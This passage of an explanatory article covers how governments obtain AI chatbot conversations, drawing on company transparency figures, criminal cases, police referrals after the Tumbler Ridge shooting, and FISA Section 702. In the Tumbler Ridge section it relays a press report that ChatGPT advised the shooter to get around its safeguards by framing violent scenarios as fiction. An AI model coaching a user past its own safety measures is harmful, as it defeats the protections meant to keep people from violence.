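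OpenAI notifies the user before handing anything over, unless the law forbids it. It may also withhold notice in other cases, for example when notice could endanger someone or when an intruder has taken over the account. If a gag order applies, OpenAI tells the user after the order expires. By then the agency might have had the reporter's chats for a year. OpenAI doesn't promise to tell users about preservation requests, but may do so "when circumstances warrant". That could alert the reporter weeks before anyone asked for the text.

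In an emergency, an agency can ask OpenAI for data without a subpoena or warrant. The agency has to explain what the danger is, why there is no time to get a subpoena or warrant, and how the data would help prevent death or serious injury. OpenAI may then disclose the data, but it does not have to.

### How the policies differ

| Company | Does content require a warrant? | Does the company tell the user? |
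|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, or an "equivalent" | Yes, before disclosure, with exceptions |
| Anthropic | Its reports mention a warrant as an example, not as a rule | Yes, unless it believes the law forbids it or there is an emergency |
| SpaceXSI (Grok) | No separate rule for content | No promise |

Google, Microsoft and Meta had general policies on government demands long before they offered chatbots. All three require a warrant before disclosing content and promise to tell users about a demand unless the law or an emergency prevents it.

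The wording for Grok is looser. SpaceXSI releases non-public information in response to "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant". "Appropriate" may mean that each kind of data requires a particular kind of document, which would make the rule much like OpenAI's. But the wording would also let the company release chats in response to a subpoena if its lawyers thought the Stored Communications Act allowed it. Elon Musk's social network X has a clearer rule, which SpaceXSI could adopt. X's *Guidelines for law enforcement* allow a subpoena or court order for private account information but require a search warrant for the contents of communications.

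The difference may not have mattered much so far, since the FBI brought a warrant when it wanted a suspect's Grok prompts. SpaceXSI doesn't say whether it notifies users of demands, and that could matter more, because a Grok user might never hear about a demand even when no court has ordered the company to keep it secret.

Pfefferkorn argues that announcing a warrant requirement in advance tells the police and the public what to expect, and makes a company's staff more consistent. She also thinks it may discourage agencies from trying something weaker than a warrant. This seems right, though a company can rewrite its policy far more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The policy also doesn't protect the reporter if the agency gets a warrant.

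Anthropic also wants agencies to request data directly from the customer where possible, which mainly affects business accounts. If the reporter used Claude through her newsroom, Anthropic would try to send the agency to her employer.

### The number of requests

OpenAI received eight government requests for content in the first half of 2024 and 146 in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. The table leaves out the first half of 2025, and the figures for 2026 cover only requests received.

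| Period | Content requests | Answered with data | Accounts disclosed | Non-content requests | Answered with data | Accounts disclosed | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan–Jun 2024 | 8 | 6 | 11 | 29 | 18 | 49 | 0 |
| Jul–Dec 2024 | 13 | 10 | 17 | 57 | 43 | 114 | 1 |
| Jul–Dec 2025 | 75 | 62 | 84 | 224 | 146 | 307 | 10 |
| Jan–Jun 2026 | 146 | – | – | 620 | – | – | 28 |

OpenAI received 13 content requests in late 2024 and almost six times as many in late 2025. Over the next six months, content requests nearly doubled and non-content requests almost tripled. ChatGPT's user growth over the same period probably doesn't account for most of the increase. Investigators seem to be learning that the records exist and how to ask for them.

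In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed some data in response to 83% of content requests and 65% of non-content requests. The rate was lower for non-content requests even though they need less legal justification, possibly because agencies send subpoenas early in an investigation, before they know whether a suspect has an account. OpenAI's reports do not separate requests it refused from those for which it had no data, so the refusal rate cannot be calculated from them.

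By contrast, OpenAI disclosed data in response to only one of the ten emergency requests it received in late 2025. It may have refused the others or found nothing, but the figure is no evidence that agencies can easily get chats by declaring an emergency. OpenAI received 28 emergency requests in early 2026, which will be a better test once disclosure figures are available.

News coverage can understate the total. *They confided in ChatGPT. Their secrets ended up in court* (Waldvogel and De Vynck, 2026) reported that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, but that figure covers only content requests. OpenAI also disclosed data about 307 accounts in response to non-content requests, although some accounts may appear in both groups.

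These are still tiny numbers for ChatGPT, which has 1.2 billion weekly users. The 146 content requests in early 2026 amount to about one for every eight million users. Pfefferkorn called the number of demands "shockingly minuscule" in March 2026, before OpenAI published the latest figures. This average is reassuring for someone no government has reason to investigate, but it is a poor guide to the reporter's own risk, because an agency looking for a leaker will concentrate on the few people who might have received the document.

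Anthropic receives far fewer requests than OpenAI. It reported none of any kind in the first half of 2025. In the second half, it received two content requests covering eight accounts and provided data for both. It also received 20 non-content requests covering 55 accounts and provided data for seven of them. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic publishes the number of preservation requests; it received seven, covering 29 accounts. The report for that half was still the latest listed when the company updated its transparency page in July 2026, so Anthropic's numbers may have risen since, as OpenAI's did.

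The two companies' account figures are not directly comparable because OpenAI counts accounts whose data it disclosed, while Anthropic appears to count all the accounts that agencies asked about. Anthropic also prefers to send agencies to its business customers, which may lower its numbers because its table doesn't include demands that go directly to a customer, such as a newsroom.

### What the totals leave out

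OpenAI's main table omits national-security demands because US law lets the company report them only in broad ranges. The table also excludes civil lawsuits, so the 20 million conversations in the New York Times case do not appear in it. It also leaves out reports that OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative. OpenAI made more than 200 of these in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026).

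A single request can cover one conversation or several years of them, and the tables count either as one request. OpenAI and Anthropic do not break requests down by country or type of crime. They also do not publish how many users received notice before disclosure or how many demands came with a gag order. The last two figures would show how often users have a real chance to object, which is the main benefit of a notice policy.

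Sealed cases are hard to study for a different reason. A company may count a sealed warrant in its total, but outsiders cannot read the warrant to learn what investigators asked for or why a judge approved it.

There is even less information about the other large chatbots, because Google, Microsoft and Meta have traditionally reported government requests for the whole company or for broad groups of services. A warrant for someone's Google account might cover Gmail, photos and Gemini chats together, and a company-wide total would not show whether the police wanted the chats or just received them along with the rest of the account. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, academics and civil-society groups, is preparing a report on how governments and others obtain AI data through legal demands, according to Abdalla.

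Police also get many chats without asking an AI company. Washington Post reporters Waldvogel and De Vynck found chatbot logs cited in 12 US court cases over two years. In many of these cases, the logs came from a search of the user's device (*Your boss, tech companies and police can read your chatbot conversations*). Michael Price of the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers told the reporters that most people consent when police ask to look through their phones.

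By contrast, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 requests in six months of 2025. Even if all 12 court cases involved OpenAI, the reporters would have found no trace of most of its disclosures. Some investigations end without charges, others are still under way, and prosecutors do not have to present everything they collect.

### What chats have proved in criminal cases

It is hard to judge how useful the companies' disclosures are. In the Maine case, agents identified their suspect without OpenAI's spreadsheet. The FBI's warrant for Grok prompts was a more ordinary demand, since agents already knew whose account they wanted. Slides from a Stanford course describe that investigation as a stalking case with harassing messages and "swatting" (making a false emergency call to send armed police to someone's home).

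Prosecutors used chats much more publicly in the trial of Jonathan Rinderknecht. They accused him of starting a small fire in Los Angeles on January 1, 2025, which smouldered underground for a week and then became the Palisades Fire, one of the most destructive in California's history. Agents found other evidence on his phone, so the chats may have come from the phone, from OpenAI, or from both.

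According to TechSpot, Rinderknecht had used ChatGPT like a diary and once asked it whether he could be held responsible for a fire caused by his fallen cigarette. MCAC's *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use* (2026) reports an agent's testimony that, shortly after officers served a search warrant, he had also asked how to delete all video messages from iCloud. Prosecutors argued that he had acted out of anger at society, and showed the jury images he had made with ChatGPT of rich people enjoying themselves while others suffered.

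None of this showed that he lit the fire. Either a guilty man or a frightened man who had been smoking nearby might ask about a cigarette. The request about iCloud suggests that he wanted to hide something, but it is unclear what. California Insider's *Palisades Fire Trial Focuses on Digital Clues and Defendant's State of Mind* reports that the judge told jurors the ChatGPT records were not evidence of the central arson claims.

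The first jury split 10–2 in favour of the defence in June 2026, and the judge declared a mistrial. One juror said afterwards that she didn't believe the chat logs proved anything. A second jury convicted Rinderknecht on November 20 (Paoletto, 2026, *California man found guilty of starting deadly Palisades Fire*). Prosecutors also had phone location data that placed him within feet of the growing fire, and they said he had lied to investigators about where he was. The verdict therefore doesn't show that the second jury gave the chat logs more weight than the first did.

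Chats were much stronger evidence in the vandalism case because the suspect's prompts came close to a confession and concerned a specific crime committed only hours earlier. The suspect, a Missouri student named Ryan Schaefer, had let police search his phone. On the night someone damaged 17 cars in a campus car park, he asked ChatGPT about the consequences, and later whether there was "any way they could know it was me". Police arrested him on the basis of these statements, and he pleaded guilty.

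In Florida, Darren Zhou sent his ex-girlfriend anonymous text messages and told ChatGPT over several months how he planned to kill her. Police did not need to demand the chats to learn of the danger, because OpenAI had contacted the FBI itself. Police wrote that the chats made the threats more credible. Zhou pleaded guilty in August 2026 and received eight years of probation.

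## Chats that reach the authorities without a court order

Reports like the one OpenAI made about Darren Zhou grow out of the monitoring that AI companies use to enforce their own rules.

### From a flagged message to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company decides whether to report a user to the police. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then read each flagged conversation in context and decide whether to dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. Most cases that lead to a ban end there. In a small number, staff investigate further and assess the risk against structured criteria, consulting mental-health experts in difficult cases. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations "indicate an imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

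OpenAI's earlier page, *Helping people when they need it most*, said only that the company "may" refer a case to the police if it involved an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It also said that OpenAI was not referring self-harm cases, out of respect for users' privacy. The newer criteria keep the word "imminent" but no longer require a user to have discussed a target, a weapon or a date, which gives staff more room for judgement.

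Anthropic's privacy policy, in a copy published by ConductAtlas, allows disclosure that the company considers necessary "to protect the health and safety of you or any other person". That wording doesn't require the danger to be imminent, and it covers users who threaten only themselves. Because the policy only permits disclosure, users can't tell from it when Anthropic will act. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, reports that Anthropic referred two conversations to police within six weeks, one from a user who had allegedly threatened its chief executive, and that it has published no threshold for either decision.

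The reporter's question about a leaked document would not meet OpenAI's test. Anthropic's test is loose enough that the question might meet it if, for example, the document named an undercover officer and publishing it could endanger the officer's life.

### What US law permits and requires

The Stored Communications Act's bar on voluntary disclosure has an exception for emergencies. Disclosure is allowed, but not required, when the provider believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury "requires disclosure without delay". The provider may act on its own initiative or at an agency's request, and no judge reviews the decision beforehand.

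The lower a company sets its threshold for reporting, the less clearly its reports fall under this exception. Someone who writes about shooting people but names no target or date may be dangerous without creating an emergency that can't wait for a warrant. The Act also allows disclosure with consent, so the company could argue that the user consented by accepting its privacy policy. A court might doubt that many users understood they were agreeing to this.

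US law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires a provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to the CyberTipline, which the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs. NCMEC, a non-profit organisation, passes reports to the police. The duty also covers child sex trafficking and online enticement. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence. The provider decides how much information about the user to include in a report, and may send the whole conversation.

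These reports far outnumber government demands for chats. OpenAI made 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 15,079 for the same months. Of these, 12,614 came from hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued ones. A year earlier, Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in six months and mentioned only hash matching.

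The reporting duty applies to the same two kinds of provider as the Stored Communications Act. If a court held that chatbot companies are neither, the duty to report and the bar on handing over chats would both stop applying to them. They would probably still report abuse material. Anthropic promises in its usage policy to report it, including AI-generated images, according to ConductAtlas' *Mandatory CSAM Reporting to Authorities*.

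### When a company's scan becomes a government search

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, not private companies. If OpenAI searches its users' chats for its own reasons and finds evidence of a crime, the police can generally use it. But if OpenAI searches on the government's behalf, that counts as a government search, and a defendant can ask the court to exclude the results for lack of a warrant.

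Courts look mainly at whether the government encouraged or took part in the search, and whether the company had its own reasons for it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated railway companies' drug tests as government searches, even where federal rules authorised the tests without requiring them, because the government had actively encouraged the testing. Section 2258A avoids this problem because it requires companies to report what they find but states that they need not look for it. In *United States v. Rosenow*, the appeals court that upheld preservation requests also found that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated the defendant for their own business reasons and so had not acted for the government.

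AI companies can make the same argument, since they scan for many kinds of misuse and don't want criminals as customers. Close cooperation with the police could weaken it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced support for law-enforcement investigators and a new detection tool. General help for the police is unlikely to make OpenAI their agent, but watching a particular user at their request might. If the agency in the leak case informally asked OpenAI to look for a paragraph from its document, and OpenAI agreed, the reporter would have a good argument that the government had searched her chats.

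Even after a lawful private search, the police may need a warrant to look further than the company did. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email, and NCMEC opened the email and all four images. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals court judge, wrote that NCMEC was acting as part of the government or as its agent, and that it had searched more than AOL had. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), another appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, held that an officer needed a warrant to open images that Google's software had matched but no employee had viewed. The Sixth Circuit had reached the opposite result in a similar case the year before.

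Human review therefore helps prosecutors. If an OpenAI employee has read a threatening conversation and sends it to the police, officers who read the same text learn nothing the company had not already seen. A conversation that only a classifier has flagged is riskier for police to open without a warrant, because classifying the meaning of a sentence is much less certain than matching a known image.

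### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier for using its models "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*.

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered banning it and referring it to the police. They banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company then required for a referral. Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities released her name.

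British Columbia gives a different account in a lawsuit it filed in San Francisco in September. The province alleges that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused, according to *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026). No court has tested the allegation. If it is true, the reviewers already thought the chats serious enough to report, so a clearer written threshold might have made little difference.

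OpenAI had also refused the province's request for the chats. Without a court order, the company could choose whether to share them with the police before the shooting or with the province afterwards.

The press has reported some of the chats' contents. According to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026), Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction, but did not describe its sources. If the report is accurate, it also shows why reviewers find such chats hard to judge, since most people who ask for violent fiction really do want fiction.

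OpenAI has asked federal courts to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it had no legal duty to warn the police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are some defence of the model, but they reflect less well on the monitoring system, because a user refused that often should be fairly easy to notice.

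The company also told the court that it does not have a psychotherapist's special duty to warn. That may well be right, since no court has applied such a duty to an AI company (Sharma, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). But the position is in some tension with Sam Altman's call for an "AI privilege" modelled on the confidentiality of lawyers and doctors, because therapists who have a duty to warn can promise less confidentiality.

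### What changed afterwards

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its referral criteria "several months ago" and would report the June 2025 account if it found it today. Global News asked when the changes took effect and got no answer. OpenAI also promised the Canadian police a direct contact and said it would get better at catching banned users who return. Solomon said that OpenAI would recheck old flagged cases under the new criteria and send any that qualified to the RCMP, but *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that the company did not confirm this to BetaKit.

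The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), an online-safety bill the government introduced in June, would create a Digital Safety Commission and require it to publish guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP. The guidelines would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than OpenAI's because the danger need not be imminent and a reasonable suspicion of risk is enough.

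The bill would require companies to publish their criteria for notifying the police, "if any", and the number of times they had done so. The Digital Safety Act that the bill would create does not require them to search for harmful content, but if a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, the chatbot would have to break off the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by people. The bill was still in committee in early December, with amendments due in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

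### Whether companies should report sooner

British Columbia alleges in its lawsuit that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy". Nobody can know what officers would have done with a report eight months before the shooting. But the police can combine a warning with things an AI company doesn't know, such as earlier complaints or whether the person has access to guns. Zhou's case shows that a report can reach investigators before anyone is hurt.

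Very few people who write about violence are planning any. Suppose that one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning a serious attack. A classifier flags 90% of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand other users. Human reviewers then refer 90% of the real cases they see and one in a thousand of the false alarms. These rates are invented for illustration, and they overstate how accurate a real system would be.

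| Stage | People planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | About 1.2 billion |
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,080 | About 1.2 million |
| Referred to the police | 972 | About 1,200 |

More than half the people referred would be innocent, even though each stage was accurate. Armed officers might visit some of them because they were writing a novel or were angry at an ex-husband. OpenAI's total of about 200 referrals in a quarter is much smaller than the total in the example. OpenAI's threshold could be strict, or it could have fewer dangerous users than the example assumes, but the total doesn't show how many of the referrals were right.

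Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published an error rate for police referrals. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI's total came without a breakdown, though Rijo reports that the company plans regular reports from early 2027. The closest available figures are for account bans. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11% of those appealed. This is a poor proxy for referral errors because people with a good case are more likely to appeal, most bans have nothing to do with violence, and a police referral presumably gets more care. The reversals do show that the systems behind the bans make tens of thousands of mistakes that the company admits.

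A second objection is that people who fear a police report will stop confiding in the chatbot, including those it might have talked out of violence. A 2014 study of therapists gives this some support. The economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of dangerous patients increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients said less or therapists avoided dangerous ones. This is one study of a different relationship, and a chatbot's advice may help less than a therapist's, but it is a reason not to assume that more reporting reduces violence.

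Geist (2026), in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, argues that companies should have to disclose how they handle such cases, not report more of them to police. An Epoch Times article on the Canadian bill warns that unclear duties, backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue, will make companies overcautious. That risk is real, although the bill's notification rules are guidelines. Publishing thresholds, referral counts and outcomes would reveal little about users, and outsiders need the outcomes to judge whether a lower threshold would help. Publishing this information would not have settled what to do about Van Rootselaar in June 2025, when reviewers had to make a decision based on the chats.

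### Chats for sale

A government may also be able to buy conversations. In December 2025 the security company Koi reported that Urban VPN Proxy, a free browser extension with more than six million users, was copying users' conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. Encryption between the browser and the chatbot company did not prevent this, because the extension read the text inside the browser. The extension's owner was affiliated with a data broker, and its privacy policy allowed it to share the data for marketing analysis.

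If the reporter had installed such an extension, OpenAI's retention periods and its insistence on a warrant would not have protected the extension's copy. The Stored Communications Act might not have stopped a sale either, because it may not cover the maker of an extension that copies web pages. Other laws, including the Wiretap Act, might make the copying illegal, but the maker would argue that users had agreed to it.

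No US agency is publicly known to have bought chatbot conversations, but agencies have bought other data that they would need a warrant to demand. The Department of Homeland Security bought phone location records, and the Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not think *Carpenter* required a warrant for data it could purchase. *Chatrie* makes it harder to demand location data, and probably chats, without a warrant. But that case concerned a demand to Google, so the government can still argue that buying data from a willing seller is not a search.

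The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would close much of this gap. It would bar law-enforcement and intelligence agencies from buying the contents of communications and other personal records from third parties, including data collected from a person's device, as the extension's data was. The House passed the bill 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it.

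## Intelligence agencies' access under US law

US intelligence agencies can secretly order companies to hand over chats instead of buying them, mainly under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978. Section 702 of the act, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from US companies without getting a court order for each person. ChatGPT has over three times as many weekly users as the United States has people, so most of its users live outside the country, where Section 702 could apply to them.

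### Collection after the law expired

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, yet agencies still collect data under it. It was originally due to lapse on April 20, but Congress extended it to April 30, as CBS News' *Trump signs short-term FISA extension* reported, and then to June 12, without changing the rules. The House also passed a three-year renewal that would have expanded the criminal penalties for abuse and required the FBI to provide written statements about its searches for Americans, according to ABC News' *House passes 3-year FISA reauthorization that will face challenges in the Senate* (2026). That bill did not become law, so the rules of the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act still apply.

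Collection continues because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves it for up to a year at a time. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders issued before the repeal stay in force until they expire. Companies that comply keep their legal immunity, and the court can hold a company in contempt for defying an order to comply. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, dates the latest approval to March 17, 2026. It also notes that in a similar gap in 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had lapsed, Yahoo refused to comply and the court ordered it to do so.

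If Congress does nothing before March 17, 2027, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target. Two Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order to fill the gap if necessary. In November the heads of national intelligence, the Justice Department and the CIA urged Congress to restore Section 702. Supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, but *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that this was still unsettled on November 18.

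### How a foreigner's chats are collected

Suppose an adviser at a foreign energy ministry uses ChatGPT at home in his own country to draft memos and translate letters.

The US attorney general and the director of national intelligence start the process with a certification describing the kinds of intelligence they want. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence lists four approved subjects: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, the drug trade. The court reviews the certification along with the agencies' rules for choosing targets, handling data and searching it. It does not approve individual targets, so no judge would see the adviser's name.

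The court sometimes rejects certifications. In February 2025 it rejected the first version of the drugs certification because the rules of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the CIA did not set a strict enough standard for information about Americans. It approved an amended version in April.

An NSA analyst could then target the adviser. The analyst must reasonably believe that the adviser is a foreigner outside the United States and that collecting his communications is likely to produce intelligence on an approved subject. Foreign intelligence includes information that relates to US foreign affairs, so the adviser's memos on gas contracts might qualify even if he isn't suspected of spying or any crime. The analyst records the reasons in writing and selects an identifier, such as the email address on the adviser's ChatGPT account. Justice Department lawyers review the decision afterwards.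 ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, about 20% more than in 2024.

The government would then send OpenAI a directive. OpenAI could challenge it before the surveillance court, but the adviser would not know about the directive. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* states that the government can use FISA to request content, which would presumably include the adviser's saved chats and uploaded files.

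Section 702 also allows ongoing collection, whereas a preservation request covers only what a company already has. If OpenAI had to copy the adviser's new messages as they arrived, deleting them afterwards would not help him. Even zero data retention might not help, because the company's servers have to process the text before discarding it.

### Whether AI companies and data centres are covered

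Section 702 applies to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that FISA defines more broadly than the Stored Communications Act does. FISA's definition already included providers of the two services that Act covers, electronic communication services and remote computing services. In 2024 Congress added any other service provider with access to "equipment that is being or may be used to transmit or store" electronic communications, with exceptions for places such as hotels, homes and restaurants.

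OpenAI almost certainly fits Section 702's definition of a provider. Even if a court put ChatGPT in neither of the older categories, OpenAI would still be a service provider with access to servers that store messages. It could argue that a prompt isn't a communication because no person receives it, but Pfefferkorn's reading of the website cases makes that argument weak. So a ruling that OpenAI falls outside the Stored Communications Act could remove the Act's protections for users while leaving the company subject to Section 702.

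The new wording probably covers data-centre operators too, because it depends on access to the equipment rather than to the data. A company that only supplies a building, power and cooling for other firms' machines may be unable to read anything on them, but it could perhaps let an agency copy a disk. If a customer had encrypted the disk and kept the key, the copy might be useless.

These conclusions are based on the law's wording, not on a known case involving an AI company. A Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow the law's definition of a provider and require a warrant to search the collected data for information about Americans.

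### An American's words in a foreigner's chats

The reporter in the leak case is American, so the agencies may not target her under Section 702. But suppose she emails the adviser to check a detail in the leaked document, and he pastes her message into ChatGPT to translate it. If he is a target, her words go to the NSA along with his.

This is called incidental collection, and it has always happened with email and phone calls. Chatbots may widen it because people routinely paste in text that others wrote. The adviser might ask a chatbot to summarize an American colleague's CV or medical report, even if the colleague had never written to him.

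The FBI may later search for the reporter's name in the data it has received. According to ODNI, an agent must write a justification, get a supervisor's or attorney's approval, and have reason to expect that the search will find foreign intelligence. The 2024 law largely banned FBI searches meant only to find evidence of a crime, so an ordinary leak prosecution should not be enough to justify a search. But an agent would have a much better case if the FBI suspected that a foreign spy service was behind the leak.

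No judge has to approve that search. Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April* describes a split among the courts over whether such searches need a warrant or a recognised exception. A federal appeals court gave some support in 2019 to the argument that they do, and a New York trial judge agreed in December 2024. The surveillance court has rejected that argument.

The reporter would be unlikely to find out. Prosecutors must notify anyone against whom they intend to use FISA evidence in court, but they did so in only six criminal proceedings in 2025. None of the notices from 2023 to 2025 involved Section 702. An agency that used the information only to identify her source would not have to give notice under that rule.

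### National security letters and individual orders

The FBI can get some account data with a national security letter, a kind of subpoena that no judge approves in advance. The signer must be the FBI director, a designated headquarters official ranked deputy assistant director or higher, or the special agent in charge of a field office. The information must be relevant to a counterterrorism or counterintelligence investigation.

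ODNI says national security letters can be used to obtain records including phone and internet transaction records, bank records and credit reports. OpenAI describes their scope more narrowly, as "limited information about a user's identity". The letters cannot be used to obtain the text of a chat. But a letter to OpenAI might identify an account's owner, and a letter to a user's bank could reveal payments for ChatGPT. The FBI issued roughly 9,000 to 11,000 letters a year between 2023 and 2025, many containing several requests.

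The law authorizing national security letters for internet records covers electronic communication services in the older, narrower sense. If a court held that OpenAI was only a remote computing service, the company might be able to refuse such a letter, but it would still have to obey a Section 702 directive.

A national security letter can come with a gag order if a senior FBI official certifies that disclosure might endanger national security, someone's safety, an investigation or diplomatic relations. The company can still consult its lawyers, and it can make the government justify the secrecy to a judge. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* notes that Congress had received proposals to require a judge's approval before the FBI issued a letter. In 2015 Congress instead revised the court review of gag orders and prohibited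 using the letters for bulk collection.

Agencies generally need an individual order to read an American's chats under FISA. A surveillance court judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and that the target uses the account. A reporter who merely received a leak should not meet that test, but a source who was working for a foreign government would. In 2025 these orders covered an estimated 606 targets, of whom 49 were "U.S. persons", a category that includes citizens and permanent residents.

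FISA also has a business records provision, but its broadest version expired in March 2020. For most investigations begun since then, the provision covers only transport companies, hotels, physical storage facilities and vehicle rental firms, so it is unlikely to apply to an AI company.

### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

Much of the spying that US agencies do outside the country falls under Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in 1981. The order does not require a court to approve foreign targets, but it also does not let agencies compel a company to help. To get the adviser's chats under the order, an agency would have to intercept them, break into a computer that holds them, or get them from another government.

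Because TLS encrypts the traffic, interception would reveal little beyond when a person used ChatGPT and perhaps some of the topics. Copying stored text from a server would reveal more, and OpenAI keeps some content outside the United States.

It is not publicly known whether any agency has done this to an AI company. ODNI's report includes figures for FISA surveillance and national security letters, but not the number of targets under the executive order. A 2022 order requires safeguards for personal information regardless of nationality and lets people in qualifying countries request a review of suspected violations.

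The expiry of Section 702 may have weakened a protection for Americans abroad. The same repeal removed Section 704, which required agencies to get a court order before targeting an American overseas in ways that would need a warrant in the United States.

| Power | Who approves its use | Whom it can target | What it could obtain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | The court approves yearly rules; analysts choose the targets | Foreigners abroad | Chats and account data |
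| Individual FISA order | A surveillance-court judge | Foreign powers and their agents, including Americans | Chats and account data |
| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Anyone whose records are relevant to the investigation | Some account, bank and credit records |
| Executive Order 12333 | The executive branch | Mainly foreigners abroad | Whatever agencies can collect without compelling the company |

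### What the companies may disclose

A company under a gag order can publish only rough totals. *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders*, a summary of the relevant law, lists four formats, which give totals in ranges of 1,000, 500, 250 or 100. The format with the narrowest ranges has the longest delay.

OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 national-security demands in the second half of 2025, affecting between 0 and 249 accounts. The range combines national security letters with FISA demands, so it doesn't show whether any of the demands sought chats. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* for the same half-year gives national-security figures only for 2024, when the company received between 0 and 99 demands targeting between 0 and 99 accounts. Anthropic reports these figures by calendar year with a one-year delay, so a demand received in January 2026 may not appear in any total until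 2028.

Neither company has therefore confirmed receiving any demands. Companies that have received none can say so. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, reports "None" for nearly every period and "1-249" for one on its *National Security* page. OpenAI's use of a range might mean that it has received at least one demand, but its lawyers may simply have preferred the standard format.

At most 249 OpenAI accounts were affected in six months, while Section 702 alone had almost 350,000 targets that year. Whatever the law allows, agencies were making little use of it to get data directly from OpenAI. They may have obtained chats through a cloud company that hosts OpenAI's service or from a target's email, and OpenAI's total would not count either case.

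This could change quickly. For the first half of 2013, Apple reported 0 to 249 demands and 0 to 249 affected accounts. In a six-month period five years later, fewer than 500 FISA requests for content affected at least 13,500 Apple accounts.

### The dispute over a warrant

*A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that, according to the government, Section 702 contributes to over 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing. That is good evidence that the agencies depend on it, though it doesn't show how much they could have learned in other ways. Individual orders could not easily replace Section 702, because it had more than 570 times as many targets as they did in 2025, and many of those targets, like the energy adviser, might not qualify as agents of a foreign power.

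Officials also point to tighter controls. FBI searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, although the 2025 figure was higher than the year before. ODNI attributes the drop largely to technical limits, new policies and more cautious staff. CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* reports that supporters and critics disagree about what the numbers show after the 56 changes Congress made in 2024. The FBI appears to look at fewer Americans' messages, but the figures don't show how many of the remaining searches a judge would have allowed.

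Civil-liberties groups object that the agencies collect Americans' messages without a warrant and that the FBI can then search them on its own authority. EFF's *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026) describes this collection as routine. In November, EFF and more than 25 other groups asked Congress to require a court order for such searches and to stop agencies from buying personal data from brokers. They also opposed putting the renewal into the defence bill, where it would get little debate. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long sought a warrant requirement, said he had never felt so close to real reform (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*).

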